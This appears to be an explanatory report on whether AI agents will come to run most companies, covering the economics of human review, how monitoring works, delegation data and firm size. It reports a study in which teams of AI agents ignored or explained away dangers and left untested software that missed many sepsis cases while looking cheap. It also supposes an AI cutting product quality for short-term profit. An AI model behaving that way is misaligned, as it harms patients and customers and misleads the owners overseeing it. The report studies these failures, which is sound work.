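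Suppose an AI orders stock for a chain of shops and makes a bad decision 2% of the time. A human reviewer catches half of these, and each catch saves $10,000. Review therefore saves an average of 2% × 50% × $10,000 = $100 per decision. If it costs $80 per decision ($40 in time, $20 in delay and $20 in good orders wrongly cancelled), the company is $20 better off. If a new model makes bad decisions only 1% of the time, a reviewer who still catches half of them saves only $50 per decision. Review still costs $80, so the company now loses $30 per decision.

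Whether that loss would ruin the company depends on how many decisions it reviews. It loses $3,000 a year if it reviews 100, which is too little for a competitor to exploit, and $30 million if it reviews a million. Byrnes's prediction that the less supervised company wins is therefore convincing for companies that check every decision, but much less so for those that check a few a month.

Larger decisions are worth reviewing for longer, but the table assumes that every review costs $80 and catches half of the mistakes.

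| AI's error rate | Gain from reviewing a decision with $10,000 at stake | Smallest loss that justifies a review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $8,000 |
| 1% | $50 | $16,000 |
| 0.1% | $5 | $160,000 |
| 0.01% | $0.50 | $1.6 million |

Companies also tend to keep a human reviewer longer for rare decisions than for common ones. An AI that orders stock every day soon has a record of how often it is wrong, but a company that builds one factory in ten years has no such record. Choosing a site takes months anyway, so another week of review adds little delay.

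A large decision doesn't justify using a reviewer with poor judgement, however, because rejecting a good plan also costs more when the decision is large. Suppose a bad factory would lose $100 million, the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes but also rejects 1% of the good plans. Catching mistakes saves an average of $500,000 per plan. If rejecting a good plan costs $20 million, the reviewer's own mistakes cost about $198,000 per plan, and review is well worth it. If rejecting a good plan costs $100 million, the reviewer's mistakes cost $990,000 per plan, and the company would be better off without the reviewer even if the reviewer worked for free. Human review is therefore most likely to be worthwhile where approving a bad plan is much worse than rejecting a good one, as with a chemical plant that might explode.

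The company's calculation also leaves out harm to other people unless the law makes the company pay for it. If each bad order cost customers another $40,000 and the company had to compensate them, reviewing would be profitable again at an error rate of 1%, with a gain of $250. Some owners will also keep reviewing at a loss because they want to stay in charge.

### Whether people improve an AI's decisions

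*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

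These examples match the general pattern, in which combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, presumably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text and images, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. All the experiments predate today's AI, which is better than people at many more tasks.

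In chess, human judgment remained useful for years after a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, a website held a tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, against opponents that included grandmasters with computers of their own. Cramton and Stephen were good at working out which program to trust in each position. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

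In chess, people could still add something for years after the best computer overtook the best person, as long as they noticed mistakes that the computer missed. People may stay useful for longer in business, because its rules change and a company can't improve by playing itself a million times. But the advantage that human-computer chess teams had in 2005 didn't last.

People who consult an AI can get worse answers than it would give if it had all the relevant information. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out details that the model needed. A founder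 who asks an AI for advice could also leave out important details, whereas an AI that runs the company can look up the sales figures itself.

Specialists also have trouble using AI advice. An interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which radiologists saw an AI's assessments of their cases. The AI was more accurate than most of them, and they moved towards its view, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing its assessments made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure.

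This suggests dividing the decisions between the human and the AI instead of having both work on each one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which the best arrangement was close to letting the AI decide alone whenever its confidence was high enough. Suppose the stock-ordering AI makes 1,000 decisions, including 10 bad ones, and eight of the bad ones are among the 100 decisions with the lowest confidence. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $80,000 and saves $50,000. Reviewing only those 100 costs $8,000 and saves $40,000. Selective review can therefore still save money when reviewing every decision no longer does, but only if the AI's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong.

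The final check could also come from an AI instead of a person. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of a chain of decision-makers, each of whom may correct a mistake or add a new one. For simple yes-or-no problems, the best order depends on each one's chance of correcting a mistake divided by their chance of introducing one. If a person corrects 50% of mistakes and spoils 1% of good decisions, the ratio is 50. An AI that corrects 80% and spoils 1% has a ratio of 80, so it should check the person's work. Hadfield and Koh expect people to come last with today's AI, but they don't think this is inevitable, and further progress could remove people from the chain.

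In *Human–AI Synergy* (2025), the usability expert Nielsen already wants companies to cut human involvement drastically, especially in analytical work, and to move people into strategy. He still sees a benefit from human help in creative work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, found that AI helped people with such work. Among 776 professionals developing product ideas at Procter & Gamble, teams with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ones. The study didn't test AI alone, so it can't show whether human help improved on what the AI would have produced by itself.

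### Getting people to pay attention

The review condition depends on reviewers checking the AI's work, and they have less reason to check as the AI gets better. Harvard's D3 research institute describes an earlier experiment on this problem, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel". He gave recruiters AI of different quality, and those with the worse AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically.

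Companies could pay reviewers to check carefully, but Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a warning from the business professor Gérard Cachon that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose careful checking takes $40 worth of effort per order and halves the chance of an error, and the company can see only whether the order later went wrong. If the error rate is 2%, checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning a bonus for a trouble-free order by one percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $4,000 to justify the effort. If the error rate is 1%, checking raises that chance by only half a point, so the bonus must be at least $8,000, which no company would pay to save $50.

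Paying for each mistake caught is much cheaper. A reviewer who earns $8,000 per real mistake and finds one in every 200 orders costs $40 per order. But the company has to confirm that each mistake is real, or the reviewer can earn money by rejecting good orders. The company could also plant mistakes to test the reviewer, as airports test security staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

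According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, managers may find that human oversight of better AI isn't worth the money. They could then delay using the better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or rely on AI alone and accept an occasional failure. Competition would favour the last choice where failures are cheap. But if one failure could bankrupt the company, managers have a reason to find a form of control that doesn't depend on a bored person's attention.

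### Limits instead of approvals

Automated trading companies solved part of this problem long ago by no longer having people approve each trade. People choose the markets and strategies, and set limits on how much the software may buy, how fast it may trade and how much it may lose. The software trades within those limits, often thousands of times a second. Since 2011, American rules have required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits before they reach the market.

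On 1 August 2012, the limits failed at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares. A technician had missed one of the company's eight servers when installing new software. When the market opened, old, forgotten code on that server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, and investors had to rescue it within days.

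A person couldn't have approved four million trades in 45 minutes. But the company's software had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. After trading started, employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working, which made the losses worse. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the account to anything that could stop the trading. An automatic cut-off at that limit would have helped far more than a more attentive employee.

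Limits can also protect a whole market. Hadfield and Koh note that trading algorithms probably worsened the Flash Crash of May 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. During the crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused trading in an important contract for five seconds. That was too short for anyone to investigate, but prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

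Other companies can copy this approach only for dangers they can measure. The owner of the bicycle-light shop can stop an AI from spending more than £5,000 a day, but can't set a similar limit to detect that it has chosen the wrong product. Many automated trading companies aren't AI-run by this report's definition, since people still choose the strategies. Their experience shows how people can stop approving ordinary decisions while still making the important ones.

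### How much people already delegate

Companies seem to delegate more to AI than individuals do. In its Economic Index of January 2026, Anthropic classed just over half of conversations with its chatbot Claude as collaborative, meaning the user was learning, refining something or giving feedback. Automated use dominated among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated. A program that asks Claude to summarise every incoming invoice also counts as automated use, so this figure doesn't measure the share of important decisions made by AI.

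Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. People usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject delegated more, getting more work out of Claude with each instruction.

Practice seems to have a similar effect. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with hundreds of past sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving everything and watched for signs of trouble instead, much as trading companies do.

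Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research and wasn't fully autonomous in any part of it.

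About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August, it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Screening them all by hand, at one action a minute, would have taken over 100,000 full-time reviewers, so software must do nearly all of it. But two people working at that speed could review the blocked actions, which came to roughly 700 a day. Paying people to review problems is therefore affordable, but only for problems the software has already flagged.

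When people check everything, they can become the slowest part of the process. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The review condition includes this delay, which grows as AI produces more for the same number of people to read.

People may also be losing their advantage in deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The researchers may have chosen unusually badly at those points, which would inflate its score. Still, at 64%, a person who always overruled Claude would do more harm than good, and a useful reviewer would have to recognise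 the 36% of cases where Claude's choice wasn't better.

Some companies that use AI heavily still find people necessary. In Every's *After Automation*, a small company that gives agents whole jobs reports that even those agents don't work well without a person. Research and programming also differ from running a company, because a programmer can often test the result the same day.

### Owners and AI managers

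Owners who stop approving decisions still need to know whether the AI is acting in their interest. They already have this principal-agent problem with human managers, who may spend company money on projects that make them look important, or may avoid risks that could get them fired. Owners respond by paying managers in shares, hiring auditors and dismissing managers who do badly.

*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, adds up three costs: what owners spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend on proving they can be trusted, and what owners lose because managers still don't do exactly what they want. Suppose a human chief executive costs $400,000 a year, made up of $200,000 in pay, $50,000 in monitoring and $150,000 in pet projects. An AI costs $50,000 in computing and $150,000 in monitoring, because its work is harder to follow. If they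 run the business equally well otherwise, the owners should choose the AI only if its departures from their wishes cost less than $200,000 a year.

Nobody knows how large that last figure would be. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can try to build AI with no wish to avoid it, which would make much monitoring unnecessary. But developers can't list everything they want in advance, just as owners can't write a complete contract with a manager, so nobody can be sure what an AI is trying to achieve. An AI told to maximise this year's profit might order cheaper seals for the bicycle lights, because customers won't return leaking lights until next year. Shares and the threat of dismissal would influence it only if it cared about money or keeping its job.

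Patel expects copying to remove the principal-agent problem inside a company but worsen it for outside shareholders. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he also assumes that every copy would have the judgement to see what matters most. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a team of copies would be so reliable.

One study compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Each had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. Catching that many cases among the test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient,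 so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

The teams' software missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' software did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the same AI behaves alone, or even from how the team did on a different job.

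The agents had no competing interests, but each had its own part of the program to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real records. When an agent on a team found a danger, it more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Across all models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team in the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Those three behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

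Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The agent in charge of safety was also an AI, which weakens the case that such failures will keep people in management. The study covered only Claude models, so other AIs may behave differently.

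The sepsis task also shows how shareholders could be misled. The software that missed more patients was cheaper to run, so an owner who saw only the costs would have thought the team was doing well. Shareholders could hire their own AI to read all of the company's records, which no human auditor could do. It would need to be different from the AI running the company. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies tend to make the same mistakes, so an auditor of the same kind might miss them.

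Shared mistakes do reduce the labor needed for one kind of human oversight, because people can find them by checking a sample of ventures. If all 100,000 ventures of Everything, Inc. use copies of the same AI, the 100 employees at its headquarters could choose 100 ventures at random and spend a full working year on each, instead of two hours on each of the 100,000. A mistake that affects 5% of the ventures would then have a 99.4% chance of turning up in at least one of those checked, and the company could correct it in every copy. The employees would almost certainly miss a mistake that only one venture had made.

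## What a new company would cost and how many there would be

Everything, Inc. would have 100,000 ventures to supervise only if there were 100,000 ventures worth starting. Starting one pays, on average, if

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the profit from a success and *C* is the cost of trying. With a 0.1% chance of making $1 million, an attempt is worth $1,000. A person who would have to give up a year's pay of $60,000 should leave the idea alone, but an AI that can try it for $500 should go ahead. Cheap attempts also make very small businesses worthwhile, such as a website that will certainly earn $800 and never any more.

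An owner who backs companies that each have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of success needs money and patience. After 1,000 independent attempts at a cost of $500,000, there is still a 37% chance that none has succeeded.

Rivals lower the value of each attempt. Suppose only one company can win the $1 million and every entrant has the same chance. With 1,000 entrants, an attempt is worth $1,000 and costs $500, so more AIs will enter until there are 2,000 and an attempt is worth only the $500 it costs. Together, those 2,000 entrants spend $1 million to win $1 million. If each attempt cost $60,000, only about 16 would enter. The number of entrants is roughly *V*/*C*, so cutting the cost of an attempt by a factor of 100 produces 100 times as many attempts but doesn't make the market any larger.

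The profit from a successful company can also shrink, because a rival AI could study its product, copy it and charge less. Chatterji and colleagues expect this problem if AI surpasses people in most fields. Good business ideas would be plentiful but hard to profit from. One person with a large staff of AIs might build a very valuable company, and then face competitors with similar staffs.

This weakens Byrnes's premise that copies of a great founder would be enormously profitable. The first few might be, but later ones would earn much less. But his conclusion about the number of companies could still be true, because people will keep launching AI founders as long as the next attempt is worth even slightly more than it costs.

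### What an attempt costs now

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices as $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written, and $0.20 per million reread from storage. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 steps to start a business, and at each step it reads 1,000 new tokens, writes 400, and rereads 100,000 stored ones. The new reading costs $40, the writing $80, and the rereading $100, for a total of $220. Without the discount for stored text, the rereading alone would cost $4,000.

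More careful thinking costs more. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per test task at its highest effort setting and scored 66. The next setting down cost $2.72 and scored 65. An owner launching 2,000 companies that each had little chance of success would probably choose the cheaper setting, while a large company might pay 38% more for slightly better decisions.

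Long projects could be disproportionately expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that people were measuring how long a task AI could do without asking what it cost. For models from 2025 and earlier, he took tasks at the limit of each model's ability and divided the AI's cost by the hours a person would need. If that hourly cost keeps rising, an AI could become able to do a month's work but cost more than an employee. A reply to Ord found instead that the cost relative to a person's pay had not risen from one leading model to the next, and that progress barely slowed even when spending on the AI was capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost.

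Registration is cheap as well, at £100 for an online application in Britain. Attracting customers is much more expensive. In Andon's trial of 15 online businesses, about 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something. If a click costs $2, each customer costs about $118, and 100 customers cost nearly $12,000, more than fifty times the cost of the computing in the example above. AI may learn to advertise better, but websites often auction their advertising space, so 2,000 AIs looking for the same customers would push up the price of a click.

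Replacing a manager with an AI saves more in an established company than in a new one, because a new company's founder often works for little or nothing at first. A typical American general manager earns about $100,000 a year. An AI working around the clock at the rate in Bottleneck's trial costs about half as much, and one that does three $2.72 tasks a day costs about $3,000 a year.

### Whether automation is worth its price

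The reader who wanted Byrnes to judge automation task by task also objected that he had left out its cost. The reader argued that much of what AI could do isn't worth paying for, and cited research on computer vision, which is software that interprets images.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have gone bad. A camera and a trained vision system could do this, but would save only about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop, install and maintain. The paper estimates that, in the American economy outside farming, only 23% of the pay for tasks computer vision could do goes to tasks that businesses would find worth automating.

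If developing the system costs $500,000, a single bakery is too small ever to get its money back, but 36 bakeries sharing the system would save that much in a year. Svanberg and colleagues use the term "minimum viable scale" for the point at which the AI becomes as cheap as the workers.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a successor study, also considers companies that automate only part of a task. It covers 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and uses a survey of 3,778 people who know the work. If each company builds its own system, the work worth automating accounts for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so companies often do best to use AI for the easy cases and pay people to handle the rest. The researchers expect this arrangement to last in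 many jobs rather than be a step towards full automation.

Byrnes again answers that an AI would work out new tasks for itself, as Bezos did, so nobody would have to develop a separate system for each task.

The vision research partly supports him. The bakery can't afford its own system, but it could rent a general AI whose developer had spread the cost over millions of customers. Li and colleagues find that the share of work worth automating rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy, and that companies that adopt it then usually automate most of the task. Some costs would remain, such as installing the bakery's camera. The reader was also right that what matters is how the full cost of a human-run company compares with that of an autonomous one. The trials so far are too small to show which is lower.

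### What cheap intelligence does not supply

An AI can write a thousand business plans in an afternoon, but each business also needs things that thinking can't produce directly. The limits that Chatterji and colleagues borrow from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, include the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherently complex problems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics.

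Capital is the most obvious limit on businesses that need premises. An investor with $1 million can pay for 2,000 online launches at $500 each, but only ten shops like Andon Market, which received $100,000. If founders were cheap, the number of websites would therefore grow much faster than the number of restaurants. Chatterji and colleagues add that if advanced AI needs a great deal of equipment, its builders will compete for money, and the cost of capital could rise quickly. A café owner would then pay more for a loan.

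Land and licences are scarce in another way. If Hoboken has one good corner for a petrol station, a thousand AIs can bid for it, but only one can have it. The bidding pushes up the rent until most of the expected profit goes to the landowner. The same could happen with AI if a few suppliers control the best models and charge a lot for them. Companies that rent those models and sell to well-informed customers would keep little profit.

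Physical work and permits take time. Suppose opening a café takes three months of planning and paperwork and nine months of building work, inspections and waiting for permits. An AI that did the planning and paperwork instantly would still need nine months. If a thousand other AIs followed its example and applied for permits, the wait at the planning office might get longer.

Energy matters most at the scale Byrnes imagines. If each AI needed one chip that used a kilowatt, including cooling, a billion AIs would use 8,760 terawatt-hours a year, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Byrnes expects future AI to need much less computing, and one chip can often serve several copies, so the total might be far lower. AIs could also design better chips and build solar farms, but the farms would need land, materials and time.

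These limits restrict the number of companies more than they favour human founders, who also need land and electricity. If an AI can run the petrol station for $50,000 a year less than a person, its owner can offer the landowner up to that much more in annual rent. People would keep the site only if the landowner preferred a human tenant or the law required one.

### Comparative advantage

Even if AIs were better than people at everything, people might still run some companies because the AIs would have more valuable things to do. Economists call this comparative advantage.

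Suppose an AI running on one chip can earn $1,000 a day designing medicines or $300 a day running a shop, while a person can earn $50 a day designing medicines or $150 running the shop. The AI earns more at either job. But if there is only one chip and one person, together they earn $1,150 a day when the AI designs medicines and the person runs the shop, and only $350 the other way round. The person runs the shop because the AI would have to give up $1,000 a day to earn $300 there.

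This depends on chips being scarce. The shop's owner will compare the profit from hiring a person with the profit from renting a chip. As long as drug companies will pay $1,000 a day for a chip, no shop can afford one. As factories make more chips, companies put them to the most valuable uses first, and the rent falls.

| Daily rent of a chip | Most the shop would pay a person per day |
|---|---|
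| $1,000 | $150 |
| $250 | $100 |
| $200 | $50 |
| $150 or less | Nothing |

If a chip's rent falls to $150, the AI leaves the owner $150 a day after rent, as much as a person working for free would. Long before the rent falls that far, the person's pay may be too low to live on. If food and housing cost $60 a day, the person has to leave the shop once the rent drops below $210. They might find other work where AI's lead is smaller, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that any of it pays a living wage. Byrnes expects people to keep making chips as long as it is profitable, so he would expect the rent to keep falling until something else, such as energy, stopped it.

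People's comparative advantage may also be in manual work rather than management. As long as robots are expensive or clumsy, AI's lead will probably be smallest in tasks such as packing parcels and making coffee. The most profitable arrangement could then be an AI manager with human staff, which is how Andon's shop and café already work. Comparative advantage can therefore protect people's jobs and still lead to a "yes" to Byrnes's question.

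Chatterji and colleagues describe a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which workers pass the problems they can't solve to people who know more. AI that can only assist helps the less knowledgeable workers. AI that can pursue projects by itself raises total output further, but widens the pay gap in favour of the most knowledgeable. Limiting AI to assisting would therefore mean less output, which voters might accept in return for more equal pay.

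### Why companies exist

The number of companies also depends on how large each one is. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that people form companies, instead of buying each piece of work from someone else, because markets have transaction costs. Buyers have to find a supplier, agree a price and check that the supplier keeps the agreement. A company avoids some of these costs by giving instructions to its own staff, but it then has to supervise them, which gets harder as it grows. In Coase's account, a company stops growing when organising one more job inside costs as much as buying it from outside.

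AI could lower both supervision and transaction costs, with results that differ from job to job. Suppose the bicycle-light shop can pack a parcel for £1.20 plus £0.10 of supervision, or pay a warehouse £1.00 plus £0.40 in transaction costs. It can also make a light for £8.00 plus £1.50 of supervision, or buy one for £8.50 plus £0.50 in transaction costs. The cheaper choice is to pack its own parcels and buy its lights. If AI cuts supervision and transaction costs by 90%, packing a parcel costs £1.21 in the shop and £1.04 at the warehouse, while a light costs £8.15 to make and £8.55 to buy. The shop would then save money by sending its packing to the warehouse and making its own lights.

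| Job | In-house, before | Outside, before | In-house, after | Outside, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a parcel | £1.30 | £1.40 | £1.21 | £1.04 |
| Making a light | £9.50 | £9.00 | £8.15 | £8.55 |

The shop now does the opposite, paying the warehouse to pack its parcels and starting to make its own lights. Cheaper coordination can therefore make companies either bigger or smaller. Once coordination costs almost nothing, each job goes to whoever can do the work most cheaply.

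### Reasons to expect giant companies

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2019) argues that companies stop growing mainly because the people in them want different things. As a company adds employees, the cost of coordinating them grows faster than the company does. Like Patel, Dai expects copies of one AI to avoid this problem, because they could ask one another for information and expect an honest answer.

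Dai thinks this would also make mergers more attractive. Suppose a battery costs £2 to make and the only manufacturer charges £6, because most customers will pay that. A lamp maker that values the battery at £4 won't buy it, so a possible gain of £2 is lost. The lamp maker could ask for a special price, but the manufacturer can't tell whether it is bluffing. If copies of one AI ran both companies after a merger, they would have no reason to bluff, and the lamp division would get the battery.

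Hadfield and Koh add that companies run by AI could learn from their own production. The more an AI produces, the more data it has for improving its work, and the company can copy each improvement to all its other AIs. This would make the largest company the cheapest producer. They also describe a model in which companies combine or separate their abilities. In this model, as the cost of organising a company falls, an economy of many specialised companies suddenly becomes one with a few giants that operate in many industries.

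The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling but doubted that shared goals would be enough. When he worked in large companies, he had difficulty because the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand, not because he wanted something else. Copies of an AI would have the same difficulty if each knew only part of the plan. The teams of Claude agents whose software missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's coordinated poorly even though they had no competing interests. Dai suggested running each division as a separate company, under a chief executive who steps in only when coordination brings a gain, but acknowledged not knowing what else makes coordination difficult.

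Shah also expected competition law to stop such mergers. Dai replied that the law mainly blocks mergers that reduce competition, and that two monopolies in different industries don't compete with each other. Dai expected that countries that allowed giant companies would grow faster and put pressure on the others. But Dai cautioned that similar theoretical arguments had once led many Western intellectuals to expect, wrongly, that central planning would outperform markets.

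### Why one company might not take over

Patel also uses Coase's account to predict much larger companies, but in *What fully automated firms will look like* he doubts that a single company will absorb the whole economy. Drawing on Branwen, he argues that internal planning can be faster and more efficient than a market but needs the outside correction that profits and losses provide. A company that grows too large can lose touch with what its customers want.

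For example, Everything, Inc. might make its own chips and charge its own divisions for them. As long as other companies sell chips, it can compare its factory's costs with their prices. If it has bought or bankrupted all of them, the factory could waste half its materials and there would be no outside price to show it. The company could recreate a market internally by setting up several chip factories and giving more money to the best, and Patel thinks something like this might work. He also expects that AI might give large companies a further advantage as they learn to get feedback faster.

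Cheaper transactions could instead lead to many small companies. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) point out in their slides for *The Coasean Singularity?* that many transaction costs are the cost of somebody's work, such as comparing offers or drafting a contract, which AI could do for much less. A company with no staff could then hire a designer, a factory and a delivery service for each order. But some people enjoy running errands and wouldn't want an AI to do it for them. The slides give the example of the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who wrote about going out to buy envelopes.

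Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) warn that cheap transactions can also cause congestion and lead sellers to make prices harder to compare. If the light shop's AI can ask 1,000 factories for a quotation at almost no cost, so can everybody else's, and each factory may receive thousands of requests a day from buyers who aren't serious. The factories might then charge for quotations or answer only customers they know, which would bring back some of the costs that AI had removed.

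A single AI system could also replace companies. Chatterji and colleagues say an AI able to plan the whole economy might make companies obsolete, although calculating how to divide scarce resources among people who want different things would be very hard even for a powerful AI. One reader of Byrnes's essay thinks an AI that served people faithfully would organise itself as one system with a shared memory instead of as companies. If so, companies could end without an AI takeover, and the answer to Byrnes's question would be "no" for a much happier reason than the one he expects.

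### Counting companies

Official statistics show how much a group's share of all companies can differ from its share of turnover. The table uses figures for Britain from the Department for Business and Trade's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025). The turnover shares exclude finance and insurance.

| British businesses at the start of 2025 | Number | Share of businesses | Share of turnover |
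|---|---|---|---|
| No employees | 4.27 million | 75% | 7% |
| 1 to 249 employees | 1.41 million | 25% | 44% |
| 250 or more employees | 8,335 | 0.15% | 49% |

If AI took over every British business without employees, it would run three quarters of the country's businesses but receive 7% of total business turnover. It would receive about half the turnover by running just the 8,335 largest, which are a tiny fraction of all businesses.

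The difference is even greater in the United States. The Census Bureau (2025) counted 36.4 million businesses in 2023, with receipts of $50.0 trillion. The 30.4 million businesses with no employees were 84% of the total but took in $1.8 trillion, under 4% of the receipts. In a later summary, the Census Bureau (2026) compares the same $1.8 trillion with GDP and gets 6.4%, but GDP counts only the value that businesses add, so it shouldn't be compared with revenue. Slightly larger businesses contribute much more. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Releases Frequently Asked Questions About Small Businesses 2026* (2026) reports that small businesses, including those with employees, are 99.9% of all businesses and produce 43.5% of GDP.

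If starting a company costs little, the number of companies could rise very quickly. For AIs to run 99% of British businesses while people kept all the existing ones, AIs would have to found about 563 million, or eight for every person in the country. Registering them at £100 each would cost £56 billion. If each took in £1,000 a year from new customers, the AI-run businesses would have only about 9% of total turnover.

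The answer also depends on what counts as a business. More than half of British businesses are sole proprietorships, meaning one self-employed person without a registered company, such as a plumber. An AI could run the plumber's business, but the plumber would still have to mend the pipes. Only about 2.1 million British businesses were companies that were trading. UKTN's *Over 5.6 million UK businesses in operation, marking new record* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 5.66 million active companies, from a different source. If an AI registered a million companies and left them idle, some counts would include them and others would not.

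Figures for new businesses have the same weakness. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026), Americans filed 534,947 business applications in September 2026, but the bureau expects only 29,022 of them, about one in 18, to lead to a business with employees within a year. If AIs filed another five million applications a month, AI applications would make up 90% of the total, even if none of the businesses ever hired anyone or sold anything.

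Britain shows no sign of such a flood so far. UKTN reports 402,000 new company registrations in the first half of 2026, 5.7% fewer than a year earlier. Cheap AI may have encouraged some founders, but new identity checks on directors and a doubling of the online registration fee in February 2026 may have put off others.

A high share of revenue would be much harder to reach through new companies alone. AI would have to found companies large enough to take customers from those 8,335 large businesses, and launching a company for $500 is only the first step. AI could reach a high share more easily if the existing large businesses handed their management over to it.
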